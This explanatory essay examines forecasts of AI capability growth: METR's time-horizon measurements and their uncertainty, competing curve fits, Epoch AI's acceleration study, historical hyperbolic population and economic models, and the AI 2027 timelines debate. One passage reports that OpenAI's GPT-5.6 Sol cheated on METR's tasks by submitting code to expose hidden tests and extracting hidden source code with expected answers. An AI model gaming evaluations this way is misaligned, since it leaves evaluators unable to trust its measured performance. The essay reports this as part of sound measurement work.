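METR's choice of tasks also changed the rate. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one, and the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old suite and 89 on the new one. METR kept the same definition of the horizon, but the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. Lower estimates for the older models and higher ones for the newer models made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new suite is better, but says it probably has a slightly different mix of task difficulty and so measures a slightly different trend.

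The trend also mainly describes the best models. METR did not retest models that had been far from the frontier at release, and it classes 11 of the 14 it did retest as state of the art. Focusing on the best models is reasonable for dating AGI, since the first system to reach the threshold will set a record. But if every model's estimate is too high or too low by some random amount, the estimates that set records will more often be too high. A constant exaggeration would not change the slope, but METR's newest estimates are the noisiest, so the exaggeration is probably largest for the newest models, which makes growth look faster. An inflated record can also keep later, accurately measured models from being classed as state of the art.

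Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation mistakenly included a penalty on steep success curves. Such penalties are commonly used to keep a fit from becoming too extreme, but this one made all the curves slightly too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

A 20% cut in the horizon is about a third of a doubling, so it delays a date extrapolated from the latest model by one month at the fastest rate in the table and two months at the slowest. It would lengthen an 89-day doubling time by only about five days, because the horizon doubled about six times between GPT-4o in 2024 and Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and the cut removes only a third of one doubling. METR's January figures predate the correction, so their doubling times are probably slightly too short.

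### The newest measurements are the least certain

To measure a horizon well, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. The January suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for only five of them. None takes more than 30 hours. Enlarging the suite cut the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but a month later METR (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated.

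METR estimates a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, which is more than the number of doublings from 16 hours to a working month. METR's Joel Becker told Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that adding or removing one task might have changed an estimate of around 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

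METR's own checks mostly lower the estimate. About 15% of its tasks are public, and without them Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference comes almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate, so the drop is probably due to the large influence of a few tasks on the estimate.

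The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are likely to be too high, for the same reason that record-setting models are likely to be lucky. One attempt to correct for this reduces Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, although METR could not rule out a correction of zero.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The next difficulty had nothing to do with the length of the tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In some cases the model submitted code designed to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the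 expected answer. Its horizon depends on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

AI had passed the working-month mark by June 2026 if cheating counts as success. If it counts as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol was still 3.9 doublings short, or between 11 months and just over two years at the rates above. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That is a sensible way to assess the model, but because the judgment relies partly on the trend, it can't also be evidence about the trend.

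Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, and METR's November update includes some far longer than those in the original suite, but they are expensive to calibrate. Lee notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, if METR could find someone willing to spend a month on it. In the update's title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state that capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure".

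### What METR's sensitivity analysis tested

These problems affect individual horizons much more than the long-run trend. Kwa and colleagues varied the tasks, the models and the scoring in many ways, and horizons still grew exponentially. They also rated tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as changing conditions or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks but improved about as fast on them as on the others. Horizons also grew exponentially on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of software problems, with an even shorter doubling time. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the time estimates for its easier problems were too low, which would exaggerate the growth.

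This stability comes mainly from the very wide range of task lengths, because of which random errors in the human times had little effect on the fitted line. Even the same tenfold error in every horizon would leave the slope unchanged and move an arrival date by only 3.3 doublings, a little under two years at the original rate.

An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), reached much the same conclusion after allowing for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

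Neither analysis settles whether the recent acceleration is real. Kwa and colleagues designed their extra experiments to detect large differences in trend, and they accept that progress could be meaningfully slower on the work needed to automate software jobs. They simulated random errors in the human times but not a consistent error in the lengths of long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. If so, the measured times for those tasks would be too short, and the true doubling time would be even shorter than METR's figure.

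The evidence is therefore good for an average doubling time of six or seven months since 2019, and fairly good for a faster pace since 2023. It is much weaker for the 89-day doubling time, which rests on fewer models and on the part of the suite with the fewest human timings. Using the 89-day figure to estimate when AI will complete tasks that take a person a working month also means extrapolating to task lengths that METR's January suite doesn't include.

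## Which curve fits, and what the fit can show

METR's 89-day and 196.5-day doubling times both come from straight lines on a logarithmic chart, so a forecaster who extends either one assumes that growth will stay exponential. The table lists the main alternatives. In it, y is a measure on which progress has looked roughly steady, such as an ECI score or the number of times the horizon has doubled, and t is time in years.

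| Curve | Formula | Speed | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant | Rises forever at the same speed |
| Line with a break at time s | y = a + bt, plus c(t − s) after s | Changes once | Rises forever at the new speed |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Goes up by the same amount every year | Has no limit, but is finite on every date |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Goes up without limit | Becomes infinite at t₀ |
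| Sigmoid | y = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | Rises until m, then falls | Levels off at K |

Suppose the horizon doubled once in the year before last and twice last year, and a forecaster wants to know when it will have doubled ten more times, which would multiply it by about a thousand. If the trend steepened a year ago and has been straight since, ten doublings take five years. On a quadratic through the same three points, they take 2.6 years. On a hyperbola, they take 1.25 years, and the horizon becomes infinite after two. All three curves match the data exactly and show a speed-up, but on the first the speed-up is already over, while on the other two it continues.

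A single straight line misses the points slightly. The best-fitting one has a slope of 1.5 doublings a year, which puts the tenth doubling almost seven years away. Someone who believes the measurements are noisy might still prefer the single line.

### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

The sigmoid is the hardest of these curves to rule out. In its formula, K is the ceiling, m is the midpoint, when the curve has reached half of K, and r is the early growth rate. Long before the midpoint, e^(−r(t − m)) is a very large number, so adding 1 to it makes almost no difference. Without the 1, the formula becomes

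K × e^(r(t − m)) = (K × e^(−rm)) × e^(rt)

This is ordinary exponential growth. Early data can show the curve's growth rate, r, and its height, which gives the product K × e^(−rm). They can't separate the ceiling K from the midpoint m, because doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve unchanged.

The next table compares an exponential trend in the time horizon with two sigmoids that start out identical to it. One sigmoid has a ceiling of 100 hours and the other 1,000 hours.

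| Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 16 hours | 15.7 | 13.8 |
| 64 hours | 60 | 39 |
| 256 hours | 204 | 72 |
| 1,024 hours | 506 | 91 |

When the exponential reaches 16 hours, the sigmoid with the lower ceiling is only 14% below it. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which is too wide to reveal a gap of that size. Reasonable modelling choices alone changed that model's 50% horizon by a factor of 1.5, and a sigmoid doesn't fall that far below the exponential until it has reached a third of its ceiling. The lack of a slowdown so far is therefore evidence against a ceiling close to today's horizons, but it is almost no evidence for or against a ceiling ten or a hundred times higher. Forecasters need a reason from outside the data to assume or reject a ceiling that high.

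### The evidence for a speed-up in 2024

A past change in the rate of progress is easier to detect than a future ceiling. Epoch AI looked for such a change in the scores of the 17 models that set a record on the ECI between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the change, fitted two lines that met at each date, and kept the pair with the smallest total squared error. The best fit put the change at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

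A line with a break always fits at least as well as a single line, because it has two more parameters to adjust. Epoch AI therefore used two standard scores that penalise extra parameters, and the broken line scored better on both, by odds of roughly 14 to 1 on one and 6 to 1 on the other. It also scored better in 80 to 90% of trials on randomly resampled data. The size and date of the speed-up are much less certain. The 90% interval for its size runs from a factor of 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

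This analysis compared a break only with a straight line. A smoothly accelerating curve might have fitted just as well, and it would imply a very different future. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addresses this gap by testing eight curves on four measures of progress:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks
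- an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code without external tools

The slowest of the eight curves was a straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola. Between them were a line with at most one break, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a line whose slope increases logarithmically. The eighth was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for all other models.

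Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. For the ECI, it used expanding-window cross-validation. It first fitted every curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted later scores, then added the next model and repeated the process until the end of the series. Its main test, chosen in advance, was the average error over the six months after each cut-off. The broad conclusions stayed the same when it repeated the analysis with four ways of selecting the data points, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases.

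The evidence for acceleration was strong on three of the four measures. The pair of separate lines predicted best across these three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate.

Only WeirdML showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent training at such restricted conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real break. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

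Six months is a sensible test period because the data don't allow much more, but it is too short to separate the curves that matter most. In the example at the start of this section, the broken line gains one doubling over the next six months and the quadratic gains 1.4. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in a single METR measurement. But the two curves reach ten doublings almost two and a half years apart.

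The success of the separate lines is also partly due to hindsight. Epoch AI chose this curve in 2026, knowing that reasoning models had become important, but a forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to draw a second line. The study also could not have shown that a sigmoid fits best, because none of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling.

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the ECI and just outside the interval for that estimate. The method may explain the mismatch, because Epoch AI's earlier analysis forced the two lines to meet and so could not represent a sudden jump. If there was a jump in September, the best-fitting connected lines would have to start rising earlier. The easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found among METR's tasks could exaggerate the speed-up in horizons, but not in the ECI or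 the mathematics index, which don't use human times.

### Four curves through METR's data

The blog post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tests whether METR's results alone can identify the right curve. METR estimates the horizons first and then the trend, but the post fits everything in one step. Each task gets its own difficulty, which depends on how long the task takes people but can be higher or lower than usual for that length. Models' ability follows a curve over time, and the post compares four: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law (which can bend either way) and a saturating curve (a sigmoid with a ceiling on ability).

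All four curves fit almost equally well. The table gives the average dates when each reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals. The post uses 125 years because the AI Futures Project has linked a horizon of about that length to its automated coder.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
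| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic give dates ten months apart for a one-month horizon and more than two and a half years apart for a 125-year horizon. The straight line's doubling time is 4.3 months, close to METR's own figure since 2023, but it reaches a one-month horizon more than a year after July 2027, the date METR's figure gave in the previous section. The post's data end with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025, before the very long horizons of 2026. The post also seems to use a calendar month of about 730 hours, which is two doublings longer than a working month.

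The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The analysis was Bayesian, so it started with a range of plausible dates and updated that range using METR's data. The range hardly changed, which means the data contain practically no information about whether or when such a date will come.

A METR researcher replied that METR has data going back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a power law with a very slight upward bend would fit the whole period best. The author then added the older models. The four curves still fitted about equally well, although the older results put a kink in the data that no single smooth curve follows closely. The author did not test a line with a break.

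This kink reconciles the post with Epoch AI's study. Progress sped up around 2024, and a straight line through the whole period since 2023 predicts badly. There are too few models in the faster period to show whether the doubling time has settled at a new value or is still falling. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that progress accelerated without knowing whether to project further acceleration.

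The definition of success changed the forecast date even more than the choice among the curves that keep rising, at least for a one-month horizon. An 80% horizon can refer to a task of average difficulty for its length, or to a task picked at random from those of that length. Random picks include some very hard tasks, which lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. With a straight line, the 80% horizon reaches one month in February 2029 for a task of average difficulty and in October 2030 for a random one.

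The size of that gap is in dispute. A statistician who works with METR used the random-task definition in a similar model and got 80% horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's, whereas *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives horizons far shorter than METR's. He suspected that the post's analysis had counted errors in METR's estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. The post treats the human times as exactly known, and its author accepts that this makes all the intervals too narrow.

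### A sigmoid and the models that came after it

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that growth may be about to level off. They fitted a sigmoid to the 50% horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found that its midpoint had already passed, on 6 June 2025. METR had also fitted a sigmoid, but reported a midpoint far in the future.

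The difference probably comes from the scale. METR fits its curves to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues fitted theirs to the horizon itself, so an error of ten minutes counts the same for GPT-5, whose horizon is over two hours, as for GPT-2, whose horizon is a few seconds. Their fit therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models, whose horizons had risen by a similar number of minutes with each release.

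The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR's curve had been chosen to minimise a different kind of error, and the sigmoid has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues say the comparison isn't fair. They also tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

They don't give a figure for the ceiling, but their curve implies one, because a sigmoid is at half its ceiling at the midpoint. Epoch AI lists METR's original estimates for the models released on either side of June 2025 as 91 minutes for o3 and 137 minutes for GPT-5. The ceiling should therefore be between 182 and 274 minutes, or roughly three to four and a half hours.

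Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the newest model in the data. Its horizon on the same set of tasks was 289 minutes, which is above the ceiling, but the interval ran from under two hours to more than 20. Opus 4.6 later reached about 12 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 11.3 even with its cheating counted as failure. METR measured these two on its newer suite, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage puts it between five and seven hours, still well below both results. Their intervals start at five hours, so neither result would be conclusive alone, but three models in a row above the ceiling make a plateau at that level very unlikely.

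The same results count against the old exponential. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, a doubling time of 196.5 days gives a horizon of a little over three hours for February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. Both curves predicted much too little progress, even though the exponential includes no slowdown.

Ge and colleagues' second model, which is harder to test, treats a system's horizon as the product of two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for the reasoning skills developers have added to it. The fitted midpoints are November 2024 and June 2026, respectively. The idea is that a new technology can take over just as an older one stops improving, so a series of S-curves looks like one long exponential. With a fixed number of technologies, though, growth slows each time one levels off, so continued exponential growth depends on new breakthroughs of similar size.

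This model's projection stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, then flattens. By that time METR's tasks had become too short for the best models, so there is little good data to check the projection against. The model is useful for showing that a forecaster would have to know whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming. Ge and colleagues say that the data alone can't rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau, and that they want to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. In the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, the question in the title became a statement that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially, which is a firmer claim than the results of early 2026 support.

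### World population and Friday the 13th

Hyperbolas have a longer record than AI benchmarks, and one of them has now passed its date. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. They had fitted it to 24 estimates covering almost two thousand years:

N = K ÷ (t₀ − t)^k

N is the number of people and t is the date. The best fit had k = 0.99, K = 179 billion and t₀ = 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, when the population would become infinite. Because k is so close to 1, the population doubles whenever the time left until t₀ halves. The typical error was about 7%, over a period that included the fall of Rome, the Black Death and the industrial revolution.

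They reasoned that because people communicate and cooperate, a larger population could become better at supporting itself instead of running short of resources. Growth would then speed up as numbers rose. The fit gave the date only to within five and a half years either way. The date was also von Foerster's 115th birthday, and Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* suggests he may have chosen it as a joke.

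In the 1970s and 1980s, the formula predicted world population better than many demographers did, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. But from about 1993 the population fell behind the formula, which gives almost 27 billion people for the start of 2020, more than three times the real number.

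The cause of the failure was visible long before 1993. According to UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster*, the growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, soon after the paper came out. The formula implied that the rate would keep rising, from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990. But the population was slightly above the curve when growth began to slow, and a total responds only gradually to a change in its growth rate, so comparing the formula with the population alone would have revealed nothing wrong for three decades. The formula fitted about five doublings of the population and then correctly predicted one more.

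Two thousand years of data did not determine the date either. The post *End of the world in 2026?* notes that t₀ = 2100 and k = 1.17 also give a reasonably good fit, at least by eye. If both curves pass through about 2.7 billion people in 1958, this one gives 5.9 billion for November 2026, when the original becomes infinite. The original margin of five and a half years held only if the formula was right.

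The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung, thinks the mathematics was sound but that it was a mistake to turn temporary demographic changes into a universal law. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *From AGI to ASI* that frictions in finite systems usually slow hyperbolic growth long before it becomes infinite, turning the hyperbola into an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows when this would happen to AI research that AI has sped up. Progress could therefore accelerate a good deal before it slows, even if the prediction of infinite growth is wrong.

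### Roodman's model of the world economy

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applies the same kind of formula to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, but with a more careful treatment of chance. The basic equation is

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is world output, and s and B are constants. If B is zero, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. The population formula corresponds to a B of about 1. Roodman estimates 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, from data going back to 10,000 BCE. At that value, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.5.

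Von Foerster and his co-authors fitted one smooth curve and treated deviations from it as errors. In Roodman's version, random shocks hit the economy at every moment and their effects carry forward. For instance, an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, and everything after it would come later too. Recorded history is one of many possible paths, and the model gives a probability distribution for output at any date. It describes the past well, with most observations falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions.

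Even with random shocks, the model makes infinite output almost certain. Starting from output in 2019, the median date is 2047, and the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 10⁻⁶⁹. No one should be that sure of anything about the world economy, especially an outcome that Roodman says would break the laws of physics. The probability assumes that the equation is true, so it leaves out the chance that the equation is wrong, which is by far the larger source of doubt.

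Recent growth is one reason for that doubt. Without the shocks and the allowance for depreciation, the equation implies that an economy 28 years from infinite output is growing by about 6.5% a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is less than 4% a year. American output per person has grown by 1.7% a year since 1820, with no long-term acceleration. Figures like these would have given early warning about the population formula in the 1960s.

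Roodman treats the 2047 date as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, rather than as a forecast. In his view, output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. His main reason for taking acceleration seriously is theoretical. When economists allow every input to production, including technology, to grow through reinvestment, their standard models produce accelerating growth or decline, and almost never produce steady growth unless it is assumed.

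## The case for doublings that keep getting shorter

METR's data can't show whether the doubling time of the time horizon will keep shrinking, so forecasters who expect it to shrink need another reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher at the AI Futures Project, gave one in response to METR's original paper. If an AI can reliably do tasks that take a professional ten years, and the horizon doubles every six months, it will be another two years before AI can do tasks that take 160 years. Kokotajlo finds that hard to believe, because a system that can manage ten years of work should already have whatever it needs for longer work.

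Kwa and colleagues make a similar argument in the paper itself. It has four steps:

1. An AGI can do any task that skilled people can do, however long it takes them, so its time horizon is infinite.
2. AGI will arrive on some particular date.
3. If every doubling takes the same time, only a finite number of doublings fit in before that date, and the horizon is still finite.
4. The doublings must therefore get shorter before AGI arrives.

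The arithmetic is sound, and anyone who gives a date for AGI already assumes it will arrive. It is less clear that an AGI's horizon would be infinite.

### Would an AGI have an infinite horizon?

METR scores a model by how often it succeeds, not by whether it does better than people, so an infinite 80% horizon requires a success rate of at least 80% on tasks of every length. People's success rate in METR's tests fell as tasks got longer, so an AI that exactly matched them would have a finite horizon even though it would be AGI. The blogger titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025) that the AI Futures Project's forecasters had raised this problem themselves and had not endorsed the argument.

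AI Futures Project defends the idea of an infinite time horizon in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, but for an AI that is far better than people. Such an AI's success rate might rise with the length of the task, or fall but level off above 80%. In either case, its 80% horizon would be infinite. The project thinks the rate is much less likely to drop below 80% on extremely long tasks, which would make the horizon enormous but finite.

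A thought experiment supports this view. A programmer who worked 100 times as fast as normal could make 100 attempts at a task in the time an ordinary programmer has for one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the programmer can tell when one has worked. Both assumptions are plausible for a program with good tests, but less so for a ten-year research project, where the same wrong idea could ruin every attempt. Also, an AI far better than people is well beyond AGI, so the horizon could still be finite when AGI arrives.

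Very long tasks add another difficulty, because METR bases a task's length on how long it takes the people who complete it. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about seven years, but many excellent mathematicians had tried and failed. A model that could complete half of all such tasks would probably count as AGI, since hardly anyone could match it. Its 50% horizon would be about seven years, which an exponential trend can reach.

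An infinite horizon also wouldn't mean that AI had started to improve faster. If we rated chess programs by how long a grandmaster would have to think about each move to beat them, the rating would have climbed steadily for decades and then jumped to infinity soon after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. The rating would have jumped even if the programs kept improving at the same pace, because its unit is human thinking time.

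### Why the doublings might shorten soon

Even if the doublings must get shorter eventually, they may not be getting shorter yet. The horizon could grow exponentially until just before AGI and then shoot up. The argument also doesn't by itself imply that AGI will arrive sooner. Someone who had treated a one-month horizon as AGI, and now learns that AGI needs an infinite one, should forecast a later date.

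Kokotajlo expects acceleration sooner because of the skills that longer tasks require. A model that can do day-long tasks but not ten-day tasks must lack some skill that only the longer tasks need. He thinks many skills matter for an hour of work but not for six minutes, and far fewer matter for ten days but not for one. If models acquire skills at a constant rate, each doubling of the horizon should take less time than the last.

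The AI Futures Project adds that long tasks rely on general skills, such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, so a model that gets better at these improves on many long tasks at once. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, expects the effect to become substantial for tasks that take weeks to months. He estimated how hard different doublings would be, then checked what his answers implied. Each doubling came out about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. He doesn't consider this strong evidence, but has found little better. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also finds much faster growth plausible around when models can do month-long tasks.

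The argument may describe people better than AI. As titotal points out, models learn from huge numbers of examples, and there are many more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. An amateur might finish a week-long programming job by following tutorials, but a year-long job needs someone with years of experience. Models may also improve gradually at skills such as planning, in which case there may be no point at which they suddenly have what they need for long tasks.

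The trend so far doesn't settle whether doublings will keep getting shorter. The AI Futures Project itself calls the speed-up of 2024 and 2025 weak evidence for shrinking doublings, and Epoch AI attributes it to reasoning models, which could have caused a one-time increase in speed.

Feedback from AI research could also shorten the doublings, and the project models it separately. The project measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The skills argument implies that each doubling needs less extra effective compute than the last, while feedback makes effective compute grow faster. Because of this feedback, doublings get shorter over time even in the "exponential" version of the project's original model.

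### Adding up the doublings

Suppose the first doubling takes a time T and each later one is a fraction s shorter. The doublings take T, T(1 − s), T(1 − s)² and so on. Call the total time for n doublings S. Multiplying S by (1 − s) moves every term along one place, so when we subtract the result from S, almost everything cancels:

S − (1 − s)S = T − T(1 − s)ⁿ

The left side equals sS, which gives

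S = T × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ) ÷ s

As n grows, (1 − s)ⁿ approaches zero and the total approaches T ÷ s, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The table shows how many months a model family with a one-hour horizon would take to reach longer horizons if the first doubling took four months.

| Horizon | Doublings | s = 0 | s = 5% | s = 10% | s = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours, a working day | 3 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
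| 128 hours, about three working weeks | 7 | 28 | 24 | 21 | 18 |
| 16,384 hours, about eight working years | 14 | 56 | 41 | 31 | 24 |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 80 | 40 | 27 |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the time horizon reaches one working day about five weeks sooner, three working weeks seven months sooner, and eight working years more than two years sooner. It becomes infinite nine months after that. A forecaster can nearly ignore s if their threshold is a few doublings away, but s largely determines the date if the threshold is years of work.

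We can learn little about s from past data for the same reason. The five weeks gained over the first three doublings equal about a third of a doubling, or a factor of about 1.2 in the horizon. That is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's horizon estimate for a single recent model.

The formula describes hyperbolic growth. Written as a function of the time t since the start, with H₀ as the starting horizon, it becomes

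horizon = H₀ ÷ (1 − st ÷ T)^k

The exponent k is log 2 ÷ log(1 ÷ (1 − s)), or about 6.6 when s is 10%. Von Foerster's population formula has the same form.

### The AI 2027 model and its critic

The AI Futures Project used this curve to forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of two models started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a first doubling of 4.5 months and an s of 10%. It put 40 to 45% of the weight on this curve and most of the rest on an exponential. One forecaster set the threshold for a superhuman coder at a horizon of 1.5 months, and Lifland set it at ten years.

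With those values, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, or around the end of 2028. The computational physicist titotal used the formula to calculate the horizon for 2030 and got a complex number. A formula that breaks down later can still be useful over a limited period, but titotal objected that the forecasters had given no good reason for choosing this one. They had also fixed s at 10% with no allowance for uncertainty, although it was one of the most important parameters.

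Another odd property of the limit T ÷ s is that it depends on neither the starting horizon nor the threshold. A model that began with a one-nanosecond horizon would pass a trillion-year threshold before the end of 2029. The AI Futures Project replies that the doubling time depends on the level of ability. A system with a much shorter horizon would be further back on the same curve, where doublings take longer, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also raise T.

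That is a fair answer, but it makes the forecast depend on the current doubling time, which is hard to measure. If s is 10%, METR's doubling times of 89, 131 and 196.5 days would put the infinite horizon 29, 43 and 65 months away, respectively.

To show how little the data constrain the forecast, titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's results. The curves were almost indistinguishable up to 2025, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six more curves, each with a plausible rationale, gave arrival dates for the superhuman coder ranging from mid-2026 to 2035, or no arrival at all.

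Events have since ruled out the fastest of the six. It made each doubling 20% shorter than the last and projected an 80% horizon of ten years by mid-2026. On METR's standard scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon that June was under 12 hours even at 50% success. The *AI 2027* curve with the other forecaster's median values projected a horizon of 1.5 months by mid-2026, so it has also missed its first date.

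The most consequential error titotal found was in how the model handled feedback from AI research. With Lifland's values, AI made algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder arrived. Between those points, the code multiplied the whole speed by equal factors, which gave 3.06 halfway. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI tools had slowed research in 2022. Lifland had meant to apply equal factors only to the part above 1, which would rise from 0.1 to 7.5 and give a halfway speed of 1.87. Correcting this mistake delayed the median by nine months.

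The AI Futures Project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Their corrections, along with a few smaller improvements by the project, moved the simpler model's median 27 months later without any new information about AI. Using Lifland's parameters, the median went from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

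The project still defends the curve and now thinks it should have given it more weight originally. It also argues that rough models are better than intuition alone, because people have to make decisions that depend on when AGI will arrive. In titotal's view, a model with so little support shouldn't guide such decisions, and people should choose plans that would work under very different forecasts. But the two sides largely agree about the data. The project liked titotal's collection of curves and agrees that the past trend is weak evidence for any of them. They disagree about whether the arguments about infinite horizons and general skills are good enough to favour one curve.

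### A parameter worth two decades

The project's next model appeared in December 2025 and replaced the superhuman coder with the automated coder. It keeps the shrinking doublings but expresses them through a "doubling difficulty growth factor", which equals 1 − s. If one doubling of the horizon requires a certain increase in effective compute, the next requires that increase times the factor. A value of 1 makes the horizon grow exponentially with effective compute. Each doubling is easier than the last if the factor is below 1 and harder if it is above 1.

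The project chose a median of 0.92, so each doubling is 8% easier than the last. It had also raised its estimate of the current doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6. Before accounting for feedback from AI research, these two changes move the date when the horizon becomes infinite from 45 months to about six years away.

One reader of titotal's critique set the factor to 1 in the new model and got 2042 as the arrival date for the automated coder. One of the model's developers made the same change, but with different values for other settings, and got 2035. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the factor alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the project's model.

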